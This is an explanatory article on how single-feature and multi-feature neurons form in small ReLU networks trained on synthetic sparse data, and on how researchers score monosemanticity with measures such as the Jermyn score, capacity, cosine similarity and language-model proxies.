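# Monosemantic and polysemantic neurons in toy ReLU networks: how single-feature neurons form and how to measure them

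## Features, neurons and networks whose features are known

A neuron in an artificial neural network combines the numbers it receives into one output number. Monosemantic neurons respond to a single property of the input, while polysemantic neurons respond to several unrelated properties. Toy ReLU networks are small networks, often with one layer of neurons, that researchers train on artificial data to find out when each kind forms.

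The question comes from interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by examining its internal workings. If every neuron stood for one thing, a researcher could label the neurons, read the weights between them and follow the computation step by step. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe an ideal image classifier in which one neuron would fire only for the colour red and another only for a dog's snout. They found some neurons like this in real networks, but few in large language models.

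Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) report in *Zoom In* that one neuron in the image-recognition network InceptionV1 responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these share a subtle property, they looked at images optimised to excite the neuron. The images contained whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. Such neurons also make the weights hard to interpret, because a single weight between two neurons with five meanings each stands for 25 possible relations at once.

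### What a neuron computes

A neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight, adds up the products and then adds a constant, the bias. An activation function turns the result into the neuron's output. The most common choice in toy networks is ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive ones alone: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A neuron with inputs x₁ to x_d therefore computes

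h = ReLU(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b).

The bias b sets a threshold. At b = −0.3 the neuron outputs zero unless the weighted inputs add up to more than 0.3, while at b = +0.3 it outputs 0.3 even when every input is zero.

Training adjusts the weights and biases to reduce a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. Squared-error loss is the sum of the squared errors on each output. If the correct values are f₁ to f_N and the outputs are y₁ to y_N, the loss is Σ(fᵢ − yᵢ)². Because the errors are squared, one error of size 1 adds as much to the loss as four errors of size ½, so a network that makes many small errors can have a lower loss than one that makes a single large error.

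### Data with known features

"Feature" is the harder word to define. Elhage and colleagues considered three meanings: any function of the input, any property that people can understand, and any property that would reliably get its own neuron in a large enough network. The first is too broad because it includes mixtures such as "cat plus car". The second leaves out properties that a network uses but nobody has named. They used the third, though they conceded that it is slightly circular. Four years later, the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defined a feature as a structure in a network's activations that both predicts a concept and causally affects its expression, without specifying the structure's mathematical form.

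Whether a neuron counts as monosemantic depends on which features we choose. *The Tangled Web They Weave* (2026) describes two hand-built networks that classify points in a plane. In one, each first-layer neuron detects one of four conditions: x > 0, x < 0, y > 0 or y < 0. In the other, the first-layer neurons mix the two coordinates. The first network is monosemantic and the second polysemantic if the features are x and y, but the labels swap if the features are coordinates along axes rotated by 45°.

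In a real network, looking at examples does not establish which features are genuine. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding by Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) that the inputs that most excite a randomly chosen direction in a network's activations form a coherent-looking group about as often as the inputs that most excite a trained neuron. Automatic tools have a similar problem. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that splits activations into a few active components at a time, produces a list of candidate features, but according to *Sparse Transformer* (2026), researchers cannot tell whether these are genuine units of the computation or products of the method.

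Synthetic data gets round this because the experimenter chooses the features before training starts. *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, by Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), uses examples that are lists of N numbers, one per feature. Each number is independently zero with probability 1 − ε and otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. A feature is one of these N independent variables, and ε is its frequency. When ε is small the features are sparse, meaning that most of them are zero in a typical example. Elhage and colleagues generate data the same way but state the sparsity S = 1 − ε instead of the frequency. They use sparse data because natural features are mostly absent. For example, most positions in a photograph contain no dog's head, and most words in a text do not refer to any particular famous person.

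Sparsity also removes the 45° ambiguity. If we replaced two sparse features f₁ and f₂ with their sum and difference, both new variables would be nonzero whenever either feature was, apart from rare coincidences, so they would not be independent. The original features are the only way to describe the data as independent, rarely active variables, apart from reordering and rescaling.

Jermyn and colleagues multiply the list of N feature values by a fixed random matrix P, which compresses it into d numbers, with d much smaller than N. The network receives only these d numbers, which feed a layer of k neurons. A second set of weights turns the neurons' outputs into the network's answer. In the simplest task, the correct answer is the original list of feature values.

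| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the experiments of Jermyn and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| N | number of features | 512 |
| d | number of input dimensions | 64 by default |
| k | number of neurons | varied; 1,024 in several runs |
| ε | frequency of each feature | 1/64 by default |

With these values, an example has an average of Nε = 8 active features out of 512. An active feature has an average squared value of ⅓, so a network that always output zero in the simplest task would have an average loss of 8/3, or about 2.7. Jermyn and colleagues also trained networks on features with unequal frequencies. They made the i-th feature's frequency proportional to i^(−1.1) to imitate language, where a few words are very common and most are rare.

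Because the features are known, the experimenter can test every neuron on every feature. A single-feature input sets one feature to 1 and the others to zero. Running all N such inputs through the network gives a table of how strongly each neuron responds to each feature. The monosemanticity score condenses each neuron's entries into one number.

Knowing the true features can also expose a failure that other measurements miss. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Korznikov and colleagues (2026) mixed 3,200 known feature directions into a space of 100 dimensions and trained sparse autoencoders to recover them. Two of the autoencoder designs accounted for about two thirds of the variance in the data, but only three of the true directions had a close match among the directions found. On a real network, a researcher could have measured the variance but not the number of matches,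 because the true directions would be unknown.

A result on synthetic data is only known to hold for the process that generated the data. Shi and colleagues note that applying it to a trained language model requires knowing how that model's features are distributed, which nobody does. Toy experiments are good evidence about what can happen and why, but much weaker evidence about how often it happens in large networks.

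### Why the neuron axes matter

The outputs of k neurons form a point in a k-dimensional space with one axis per neuron. Switching on a feature moves the point in some direction. A neuron is monosemantic if only one feature moves the point along that neuron's axis, so whether a neuron is monosemantic depends on how the feature directions lie relative to the axes.

In a linear layer, with no activation function, the axes are arbitrary. Suppose the layer computes h = Ax and the next one computes y = Bh, where A and B are weight matrices. If we replace A with MA and B with BM⁻¹, where M is any invertible matrix, such as a rotation, the output becomes BM⁻¹MAx, which still equals BAx for every input. But each neuron now responds to a different mixture of features. Elhage and colleagues call this a non-privileged basis, and there is little point in asking what an individual neuron in such a layer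 means.

Applying a ReLU to each neuron breaks the equivalence, because the ReLU sits between M and M⁻¹ and stops them from cancelling. For example, ReLU turns the point (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the point 45° anticlockwise first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). As *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) notes, the only transformations a ReLU layer still allows are reordering and rescaling the neurons. Neither mixes neurons, so a monosemantic neuron stays monosemantic. This is why *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) reserves the word "neuron" for values taken immediately after an activation function has acted on each unit separately.

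Representations in trained networks align with the axes on which the activation function acts. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) trained small networks to compress and reconstruct images, but applied the activation function along directions that seldom coincided with the neurons' own axes. After training, the representations of the images clustered around these new directions and showed no preference for the neuron axes. Untrained networks showed no such clustering.

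The same effect may occur in full-scale language models. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, looked for the smallest set of units in Llama 3.1 8B that could reproduce the model's choice between singular and plural verbs. The sets were about 100 times smaller when they took the units just after the activation function than when they took them from the layer's output, where no activation function singles out the axes. They hypothesize that the special status of the neuron axes explains the gap.

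An activation function makes it meaningful to ask whether features line up with neurons, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

### Polysemanticity without superposition

A common explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, in which the network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that are not at right angles. Polysemanticity describes what a neuron responds to, while superposition describes how the feature directions lie relative to one another, though people often use the two words interchangeably. A two-dimensional example, which Shi and colleagues also use, shows the difference.

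In a linear layer with two neurons, feature 1 might have the direction (1, 0) and feature 2 the direction (0, 1), so that each neuron responds to one feature. Rotating both directions by 45° gives (0.71, 0.71) and (−0.71, 0.71). Feature 1 now raises both neurons, while feature 2 lowers the first and raises the second, so both neurons are polysemantic. But there is no superposition, because the layer still has only two features in two dimensions and their directions are still perpendicular (their dot product is −0.5 + 0.5 = 0). Rotating back recovers both values exactly.

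If each neuron has a ReLU, the rotation can lose information. When both features are active at strength ½, the neurons output (0, 0.71). When only feature 2 is active, at full strength, the sums are (−0.71, 0.71), and ReLU sets the first to zero, giving (0, 0.71) again. Later layers therefore receive the same input in both cases. A bias of +0.71 on the first neuron prevents this by keeping its sum from falling below zero. So a ReLU layer can also have polysemantic neurons without superposition, given suitable biases.

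Polysemanticity and superposition also need different evidence. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* calls polysemanticity local, because one neuron is enough to demonstrate it, and superposition global, because proving it requires finding more features than there are neurons. A list of polysemantic neurons therefore does not prove superposition, and Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis. Shi and colleagues add that polysemantic neurons also occur in networks with more than enough neurons for all their features.

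### Interference

When features outnumber dimensions, perpendicular directions run out. Consider three features in two dimensions, with directions of length 1 spaced 120° apart:

w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87), w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87).

The layer stores the point h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + f₃w₃. To read feature 1 back, a later layer takes the dot product of h with w₁, multiplying the two entry by entry and adding the results. The dot product of any two of these directions is −½, so the reading is f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃. The first term is the true value, and the other two are interference, the false signal that active features add to the reading of another feature.

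The error depends on how many features are active. If only feature 1 is on, at strength 1, the three readings are 1, −½ and −½. A ReLU sets the two negative readings to 0, and the output matches the input exactly. If features 1 and 2 are both on at strength 1, the readings are ½, ½ and −1. The ReLU correctly sets the third to 0, but both active features appear at half their strength, for a squared error of ½. If all three are on at strength 1, the directions cancel and h is zero, just as if no feature were active, so the squared error is 3.

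Sparsity determines whether the three features should share two dimensions. For simplicity, suppose active features always have strength 1. Exactly two features are active with probability 3ε²(1 − ε) and all three with probability ε³, so the average loss from sharing is 1.5ε² + 1.5ε³. Giving two features a dimension each and ignoring the third produces a loss of 1 whenever the third is active, or ε on average. At ε = 1/64, the average loss is about 0.0004 from sharing and about 0.016 from ignoring a feature, some 42 times as much. The advantage of sharing shrinks as features become more frequent and disappears at ε ≈ 0.46.

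ReLU can remove the interference in this example because all of it is negative. With more features in the same space, some directions are less than 90° apart, so an active feature produces small positive readings for its neighbours. A negative bias can push those readings below zero. A bias of −0.2 removes a false reading of 0.2, but it also lowers a true reading of 1 to 0.8.

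## A score for how many features a neuron responds to

A negative bias can remove all of a neuron's small false readings, so that it responds to only one feature. To count such neurons, Jermyn and colleagues gave every neuron a monosemanticity score, which is the share of its total response that comes from its strongest feature.

### The formula

Let F_j be the single-feature input for feature j, and let h_i(F_j) be the output of neuron i on that input. The score of neuron i is

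r_i = max_j h_i(F_j) / (δ + Σ_j max(0, h_i(F_j))), with δ = 10⁻¹⁰.

The numerator is the neuron's largest response to any single feature. The denominator is the sum of its positive responses to all N features, plus a tiny constant. If the neuron responds to only one feature, the two are practically equal, so the score is 1. If it responds equally to m features, the score is 1/m. Responses of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.8/(0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.8.

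The constant δ matters only when a neuron responds to no features, in which case it makes the score 0 instead of the undefined 0/0. A neuron that outputs 0.5 for one feature and 0 for the rest still scores 1 to nine decimal places.

The denominator uses max(0, …) to handle activation functions other than ReLU. GELU, a smoothed version of ReLU, gives small negative outputs when a neuron is inactive. If these counted in the sum, they would cancel positive responses. For example, a neuron with responses of 1 and 0.5, and ten more of −0.1, would score 1/0.5 = 2. A GELU neuron whose responses are all negative still has a negative numerator and only δ in the denominator. If its largest response is −0.1, its score is minus one billion. Such a neuron correctly fails any cutoff, but its score would ruin an average over all neurons.

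Doubling a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias doubles all its responses but leaves the score unchanged. This is desirable because doubling those parameters and halving the neuron's outgoing weights doesn't change the network's output.

The score is not quite a count of features, though. A neuron can score ½ by responding equally to two features, or by responding at strength 1 to one feature and at strength 0.01 to a hundred others. Only the first neuron is ambiguous, since the second responds far more strongly to one feature than to any other.

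### The cutoff

Jermyn and colleagues call a neuron monosemantic if its score is above 0.999. Its responses to all other features must then add up to less than about a thousandth of its strongest response. With 511 other features, that allows an average of about two millionths of the strongest response for each.

When a network compresses 512 features into 64 dimensions, hardly any two feature directions are exactly perpendicular, so a neuron with no bias responds to many features. Suppose the compressed features have random directions of length 1, and a neuron's weights equal the direction of feature 1. The neuron's weighted sum is 1 when only feature 1 is on. When only one of the other features is on, the sum is typically about 1/√64, or 0.125, in size, and it is positive for about half of them. Those positive values add up to about 25, so with no bias the neuron scores only about 1/(1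 + 25), or 0.04.

Adding a bias of −0.5 lowers the neuron's response to feature 1 to 0.5. The sums for the other features almost always end up below zero, so ReLU turns them into exact zeros and the score jumps to 1. A ReLU neuron can pass such a strict test because its threshold sets small responses to zero instead of shrinking them.

Trained networks contain neurons like this. For a network with 1,024 neurons, Jermyn and colleagues plotted the fraction of neurons that score below each cutoff, at several stages of training. The curve has a sharp spike at 1, so a sizeable group of neurons scores almost exactly 1. Any cutoff just below 1 captures the whole group. If the curve had climbed smoothly, the number of neurons counted as monosemantic would have depended heavily on the cutoff.

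They concede that the exact value of 0.999 is arbitrary, and they use it mainly to follow trends as they change the network or the data. They call neurons that score between 0.9 and 0.999 "mostly-monosemantic".

Their absolute-value task requires a different version of the score. The network receives a compressed form of the difference between two lists of feature values. Each entry of the difference lies between −1 and 1, and the correct output is its absolute value. Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a natural solution has one neuron for positive values of a feature and another for negative values. The second neuron gives no output on an ordinary single-feature input and would score 0. Jermyn and colleagues therefore replaced h_i(F_j) with h_i(F_j) + h_i(−F_j), where −F_j sets feature j to −1, which gives both neurons a score of 1. The new version also lowers the score of a neuron that fires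 when feature 1 is positive or feature 2 is negative, from 1 to ½.

### The sorted activation map

A single number per neuron can hide a lot, so Jermyn and colleagues checked the score against a picture of every response. Anyone with a trained toy network can build this sorted activation map in four steps:

1. Run all N single-feature inputs through the network and record the outputs in a table, with one row per neuron and one column per feature.
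2. Sort the rows by score, with the highest at the top.
3. For each feature, find the neuron it activates most strongly, and arrange the columns in the order of those neurons.
4. Colour each entry according to its size.

For a network with 1,024 neurons and 512 features, the table has 524,288 entries, but filling it takes only 512 inputs. Chris Olah suggested how to order the columns.

Here is an invented example with five neurons and four features, after sorting:

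| Neuron | Score | Feature 3 | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| E | 0.67 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| A | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neurons B and D each have a single entry, and in a large map many such rows form a diagonal line. Neuron A responds to every feature, and a group of such rows forms a horizontal band. Neuron C's row is blank because no feature activates it on its own. A blank column would mean that a feature activates no neuron on its own, and the scores alone would not show this. If two monosemantic neurons share a feature, the column's position depends on the stronger neuron, and the weaker neuron's entry sits off the diagonal.

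The diagonal alone is weak evidence that a network is monosemantic, because sorting would also line up the largest entry in each column of a table of random numbers. In a monosemantic network, the rest of each row is also empty. Many of the top rows in the trained networks met this condition, with a single entry each, while some of the lower rows had entries for a large fraction of the features.

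However, the map and the score come from the same single-feature inputs. We can use the map to confirm that the score summarizes each row fairly, but not to tell whether single-feature inputs are a good test.

### Where the score goes wrong

The simple neurons below show what the score misses. Here, a neuron's weight on a feature is the amount the feature adds to the neuron's sum when the feature has strength 1.

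A neuron with weight 1 on one of 512 features, weight 0 on the others, and a bias of +0.1 is monosemantic, because only one feature affects it. But the bias makes it output 0.1 on each of the other 511 single-feature inputs, so its score is 1.1/(1.1 + 511 × 0.1), or about 0.02. That would rank it among the most polysemantic neurons in the network. Subtracting the neuron's output on the all-zero input from each response before computing the score corrects this and gives a score of 1.

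This neuron can't exist in the default set-up of Jermyn and colleagues. To have weight 0 on 511 features, its vector of 64 incoming weights would have to be perpendicular to 511 random directions in a 64-dimensional space, which is only possible if all 64 weights are zero. The problem is more serious in toy networks that receive their features uncompressed.

The score can also be too low, which is harder to fix. Suppose a neuron has weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.5 on three features and a bias of −0.6. At full strength, the first feature alone produces an output of 0.4, while each of the others alone gives a sum of −0.1 and so an output of zero. The score is therefore 1. But if the other two features occur together at full strength, the sum is 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the neuron gives the same output as it does for the first feature.

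With sparse data this rarely happens. At the default frequency of 1/64, the two weaker features together activate the neuron about 1/80 as often as the first feature does. But a neuron in a network with 512 compressed features has small weights on hundreds of them, and about eight are active in a typical example. By a rough calculation, for the earlier neuron whose weights match feature 1 and whose bias is −0.5, the combined interference from other features exceeds the threshold in about 1% of examples, while feature 1 activates the neuron in about 0.8%. So a neuron with a perfect score could fire without its feature about as often as with it, although the false responses would mostly be weaker. Training can reduce this interference somewhat, but can't eliminate it with so many features in 64 dimensions.

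A score of 1 therefore means that no other feature activates the neuron by itself, but the neuron could still fire when its feature is absent.

Dead neurons, which never fire, score 0, so they land at the bottom of the map alongside the most polysemantic neurons. Labeling every neuron below the cutoff polysemantic would therefore include dead neurons by mistake. Jermyn and colleagues found some neurons in one of their networks that had large negative biases and seemed to be unused. A score of 0 doesn't prove that a neuron is dead, however. With weights of 1 on two features and a bias of −1.2, a neuron outputs 0 when either feature is active alone but 0.8 when both are at full strength.

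Suppression doesn't count either, so a neuron that one feature excites and another switches off can score 1.

Finally, the score depends only on what activates a neuron, not on how the neuron affects the network's output. A neuron with a perfect score may have outgoing weights of zero and contribute nothing to the answer, or it may respond to one feature but raise the network's output for two. In *Revenge of Monosemanticity*, Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2026) avoid part of this problem by ranking neurons by a measure of importance that includes the outgoing weight. They analyse only the smallest group of neurons that makes up 99.9% of the total importance. In their networks, which have a single layer of 4,096 neurons, that group contained about 3,879 neurons with ReLU but only about 249 with SwiGLU, an activation function that multiplies two weighted sums together. With SwiGLU,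 a count that treated all 4,096 neurons equally would mostly describe neurons that hardly matter.

### Capacity

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, score features instead of neurons. Let v_j be the list of weights that connect feature j to each neuron, which is also the direction in which the feature moves the layer's sums. The capacity of feature j is

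C_j = (v_j · v_j)² / Σ_l (v_j · v_l)²,

where the sum runs over all N features, including j itself. If v_j is perpendicular to every other direction, only the term for j survives and the capacity is 1. Two features with identical or exactly opposite directions of equal length have a capacity of ½ each. The three directions spaced 120° apart, with dot products of −½, each have a capacity of 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = ⅔. The three capacities add up to 2, the number of dimensions, and Scherlis and colleagues prove that the total can never exceed that number. For this reason they interpret capacity as the fraction of a dimension that a feature has to itself. Elhage and colleagues had introduced the same quantity under the name "dimensionality".

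Capacity also measures how well a later layer can read a feature with a dot product. If the features are independent and vary equally, capacity equals the squared correlation between the feature's true value and the recovered value. In the 120° example, the recovered value is f₁ − ½f₂ − ½f₃, and f₁ accounts for two thirds of its variance.

Rotating all the feature directions together leaves their dot products unchanged, so capacity does not depend on how features line up with neurons. If two perpendicular features are rotated by 45°, both keep a capacity of 1, but one of the two neurons then responds equally to both features and scores ½. Scherlis and colleagues acknowledge that rotation is a separate cause of polysemantic neurons but do not study it.

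Neurons can also score 1 when every feature has a capacity below 1. In the 120° example, each feature has a capacity of ⅔. If the two neurons each have a ReLU, the first responds only to feature 1 and the second only to feature 2, so both score 1. Feature 3 lowers both neurons' sums and activates neither. The two measures differ because capacity measures how features share space before the activation function is applied, while the monosemanticity score measures the neurons' responses afterwards. Capacity is better for studying how a network divides limited space among its features, but it can't identify a monosemantic neuron.

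### Cosine similarity

A third approach compares a neuron's incoming weights directly with the features. Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, use the maximum cosine similarity. If w is the neuron's list of incoming weights and p_j is the direction of feature j in the input space, the measure is

max_j (w · p_j) / (‖w‖ ‖p_j‖),

where ‖w‖ is the length of w. The result is 1 only if the weights point exactly along one of the features.

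Chen and colleagues count a neuron as aligned with a feature if the angle between them is less than a third of the smallest angle between any two features. No neuron can be that close to two features, so each aligned neuron has exactly one. In one experiment they trained sparse autoencoders with 2,048 neurons on 256 features in 48 dimensions, and the rule gave a cosine cutoff of 0.946, or about 19°. They also report the feature recovery rate, the fraction of features with at least one aligned neuron. This rate dropped sharply when, for some pair of features, one was present in about 1/16 of the other's examples.

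The bias does not enter into cosine similarity, so this measure and the monosemanticity score often disagree:

| Neuron | Monosemanticity score | Maximum cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Weight 1 on one of 512 perpendicular features, bias +0.1 | 0.02 | 1 |
| Weights 1, 0.5 and 0.5 on perpendicular features, bias −0.6 | 1 | 0.82 |
| Weights equal to one of 512 directions in 64 dimensions, no bias | about 0.04 | 1 |
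| The same weights, bias −0.5 | almost always 1 | 1 |

Cosine similarity gives a sensible answer for the first two neurons. For perpendicular features, Chen and colleagues' rule sets a cutoff of cos 30°, or 0.87, so the second neuron fails. But cosine similarity is the same for the last two neurons, even though a neuron without a bias responds to about half of all features.

Abedsoltan and colleagues measured both properties in networks trained on data from 25 clusters in 60 dimensions. Each cluster had one coordinate that identified it and another that determined the correct answer. They called a neuron specialized if its weights lay almost entirely in the plane of one cluster's two coordinates, with a cosine of at least 0.9. They also measured the share of the neuron's mean squared output that came from that cluster. This share was more than half for about 66% of the specialized neurons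 with ReLU, 46% with GELU, and 96% with ReGLU, a gated version of ReLU. The share would have been 4% if every cluster had activated a neuron equally. So weights that match one cluster make a monosemantic response much more likely but don't guarantee it.

Their share is similar to the score of Jermyn and colleagues, but it is computed from ordinary examples instead of single-feature inputs, so it includes activations caused by combinations of features. It is also more lenient, because squaring shrinks small responses relative to large ones. Responses of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1 give 0.64/0.66, or 0.97, instead of 0.8.

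### Measures for language models

None of these formulas applies directly to a language model, because its true features are unknown. Researchers have to use substitutes, and whether a neuron counts as monosemantic can depend on how finely they divide up meanings. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) gives the example of a unit that responds to cats and dogs, which is monosemantic if the feature is "mammal" and polysemantic if the features are species.

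One option is to choose the concepts in advance and use labelled text. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) lists the 80 neurons with the highest average activation for each of several concepts and measures how much the lists overlap. For four parts of speech in the language model Gemma-2-2B, about 38% of the neurons on at least one list were on all four. The figure was about 18% for a sparse autoencoder with 16,000 units.

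Overlap counts a shared neuron as polysemantic even if it responds at very different strengths to different concepts, so Fereidouni and colleagues also compared the full range of activations that each concept produces. Their separability score uses the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of how much probability distributions differ. The score is 0 if a neuron's activations have the same distribution for every concept and 1 if no two concepts share any activation values. On encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, the average score was 0.405 for the model's own neurons, 0.621 for the 16,000-unit autoencoder and 0.680 for one with 65,000 units.

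They argue that a neuron with clearly separate responses to several concepts may still count as monosemantic. This requirement is much weaker than the one for toy networks. A neuron that outputs 0.5 for one concept and 1 for another has perfect separability but a monosemanticity score of only 0.67. Its exact output is enough to tell which concept is present. However, each outgoing weight multiplies both outputs by the same factor, so the neuron still has two meanings for anyone reading the network's weights.

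#### Scores without labels

Wang, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Towards Emergence*, use a score that needs no labels. For each input, the score is the squared difference between a neuron's output and its average output, divided by the variance. A neuron that is usually quiet and occasionally fires strongly scores high when it fires. To validate the score, they picked the ten most monosemantic neurons in each of six Pythia language models using sparse probing, which looks for neurons whose output predicts a labelled feature. Those neurons scored much higher on inputs with their feature than on other inputs, and higher than randomly chosen neurons did on their own best features.

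The validation shows that known monosemantic neurons have high scores, but not that a neuron with a high score responds to only one feature. Suppose a neuron outputs 1 in a fraction q of examples and 0 in the rest. Its score when it fires is (1 − q)/q. A neuron that responds to one feature with a frequency of 1/64 scores 63. One that responds to two such features scores about 31, but so does a neuron that responds to a single feature with a frequency of 1/32. The score measures how rarely a neuron fires, which depends on both how many features it responds to and how common they are.

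An older substitute for the score is a neuron's bias multiplied by the length of its incoming weight vector. *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?* (Yan, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) reviews the reasoning behind it. If n features share two dimensions and only one is active at a time, the product should be cos(2π/n)/(cos(2π/n) − 1), which is 0 for four features and −1 for six. A more negative product therefore counts as evidence of more features and less monosemanticity. But in the toy networks of Jermyn and colleagues, the monosemantic neurons have negative biases. Both can be true because crowded features need a strong threshold to keep a neuron from responding to neighbouring features. The product seems to be a better guide to how crowded the features are than to how many of them activate a given neuron.

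The choice of measure affects what researchers conclude about large models. Using the weight-and-bias product, Yan and colleagues found no consistent relation between size and monosemanticity. For example, Pythia-410M scored as more monosemantic than Pythia-6.9B, but Pythia-1B scored as less monosemantic than Pythia-1.4B. Yan and colleagues warn that such comparisons are unreliable because models also differ in their training data and methods. Wang and colleagues, using their own score on the same family of models, reported that monosemanticity declined with size. That score depends strongly on how often neurons fire, so the decline could also mean that neurons in larger models fire less selectively for reasons other than having more meanings.

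Yan and colleagues prefer to use cosine similarity to measure how much a layer's activations differ between inputs. Like capacity, this measure stays the same if all the activations rotate together, so it can't show whether individual neurons line up with individual features. But it has the advantage of working on Llama models, which have no bias terms.

Other measures test whether a unit's behaviour is coherent or repeatable. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) calculates how many other active units are shared by all the images that activate a unit. A unit that never activates scores 0, so here too dead units rank with the least monosemantic ones. Chen and colleagues no longer had true features to compare with when they moved from synthetic data to the language model Qwen2.5-1.5B. They instead trained each autoencoder three times from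 different random starting points and checked whether each unit had a close match in the other two runs. This tests only consistency, so a unit that mixed two features would pass if it turned up in every run.

#### Shared words and separate meanings

Even a good measure of overlap can count a neuron as polysemantic when it only detects a word with several meanings. For example, a neuron that fires for "bank" in sentences about lenders and about rivers may simply detect the word. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, tested how much this matters. They compared pairs of sentences in a two-by-two design that varied whether the target words matched and whether their meanings matched. They used 407 ambiguous words and nine language models with 110 million to 70 billion parameters.

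In every model, the same word with two different meanings produced more similar neuron activations than two different words with the same meaning. Ait Hou and Hwa divide this difference in similarity by the difference between pairs that share both word and meaning and pairs that share neither. In GPT-2 the resulting fraction fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the effect of the word weakened but never disappeared.

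About 57% of the input pairs that made neurons count as polysemantic under standard measures shared a word form. The dataset contained only ambiguous words, so this percentage cannot be applied to apparent polysemanticity in general. The problem persisted in sparse autoencoders, where 18–36% of the features active on these words responded about equally to both senses. In GPT-2, an autoencoder with four times as many features had nearly the same rate. One feature responded this way to 232 ambiguous words and fired on 47.5% of all inputs, although its automatically generated label described it as detecting intensifying adjectives and adverbs.

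A neuron that detects the word "bank" has one meaning if word forms count as features and two if only word senses do, so whether it is monosemantic again depends on the choice of features. Ait Hou and Hwa claim only that such a neuron is not evidence of superposition, because the model has not combined two unrelated concepts in it. They also tested a correction that lowers the polysemanticity score of neurons that reliably detect a particular word. In GPT-2, it reclassified 6.5% of the flagged neurons in one middle layer and 10.4% on average across layers. They consider this a lower bound because they corrected only for the 50 strongest detectors of each word. The method needs text in which people have labelled the sense of each word, so for now it works only in controlled tests.

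## Networks with fewer neurons than features

A layer with fewer neurons than features can't give every feature its own neuron. Either the network ignores some features, or some neurons respond to several. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks and found that which of these happens depends on how rare and how important the features are.

### Ten features and five neurons

Their network has one layer of neurons, with a ReLU on the neurons and another on the outputs:

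h = ReLU(Wx), y = ReLU(Wᵀh + b).

Here x is the list of feature values. The network receives x uncompressed and should output x itself. Wᵀ is W with its rows and columns swapped, so the weight from a feature to a neuron is also the weight from that neuron back to the feature's output. Only the outputs have biases.

The features differ in importance, which is the factor by which the loss multiplies a feature's squared error. Feature i has importance 0.75^i, so an error on the tenth feature adds about a thirteenth as much to the loss as the same error on the first. With N = 10 features and k = 5 neurons, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 networks at each of several feature frequencies and examined the one with the lowest loss:

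| Feature frequency ε | Neurons with one feature | Shared neurons | Features represented |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 0.5 and above | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| about 0.2 to 0.5 | 3 | 2 | 6 |
| 0.15 | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 0.12 | 1 | 4 | 7 |
| 0.05 to 0.08 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| 0.04 and below | 0 | 5 | 10 |

When features are common, the network represents five of them with one neuron each and ignores the rest. Between 0.2 and 0.5, the three most important features keep their own neurons, and the next three share the remaining two. One of those three has positive weights to both neurons. Each of the others has a positive weight to one neuron and a negative weight to the other. When only one of the three features is active, the two neurons therefore output (1, 1), (1, 0) or (0, 1), apart from scale. Each of these two neurons responds to two features, so both outputs are needed to identify the active one.

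The codes become denser as the features become rarer. At ε = 0.12, one of the four shared neurons separates more important features from less important ones. The more important features each also activate two of the other three neurons, while the less important ones each activate a single neuron. At ε = 0.04 and below, every feature corresponds to a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, and each neuron belongs to four, so a neuron that responded equally to its four features would have a monosemanticity score of ¼.

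Picking the best of 1,000 networks shows which solution has the lowest loss. A single training run may produce a different solution, although typical solutions were often similar. Marius Hobbhahn repeated these experiments and reported identical findings in a comment published with Elhage and colleagues' paper.

A bigger problem is that the network gains nothing from the ReLU on its neurons, because copying an input is a linear task. If the neurons have biases, training makes all the biases positive, which keeps the neurons in the range where ReLU changes nothing. Without biases, the combined input from many features can have the same effect. Elhage and colleagues kept the network small partly for this reason and then switched to a task that can't be done without ReLU.

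### Computing absolute values

In the new task, the correct output for each feature is its absolute value. An active feature is now drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, and the incoming and outgoing weights are separate:

h = ReLU(W₁x), y = ReLU(W₂h + b).

As in the absolute-value task of Jermyn and colleagues, two neurons are enough to handle one feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). If x = −0.6, the neurons output 0 and 0.6, which sum to 0.6. A network with three features and six neurons learned this solution, apart from differences in scale that don't affect the output.

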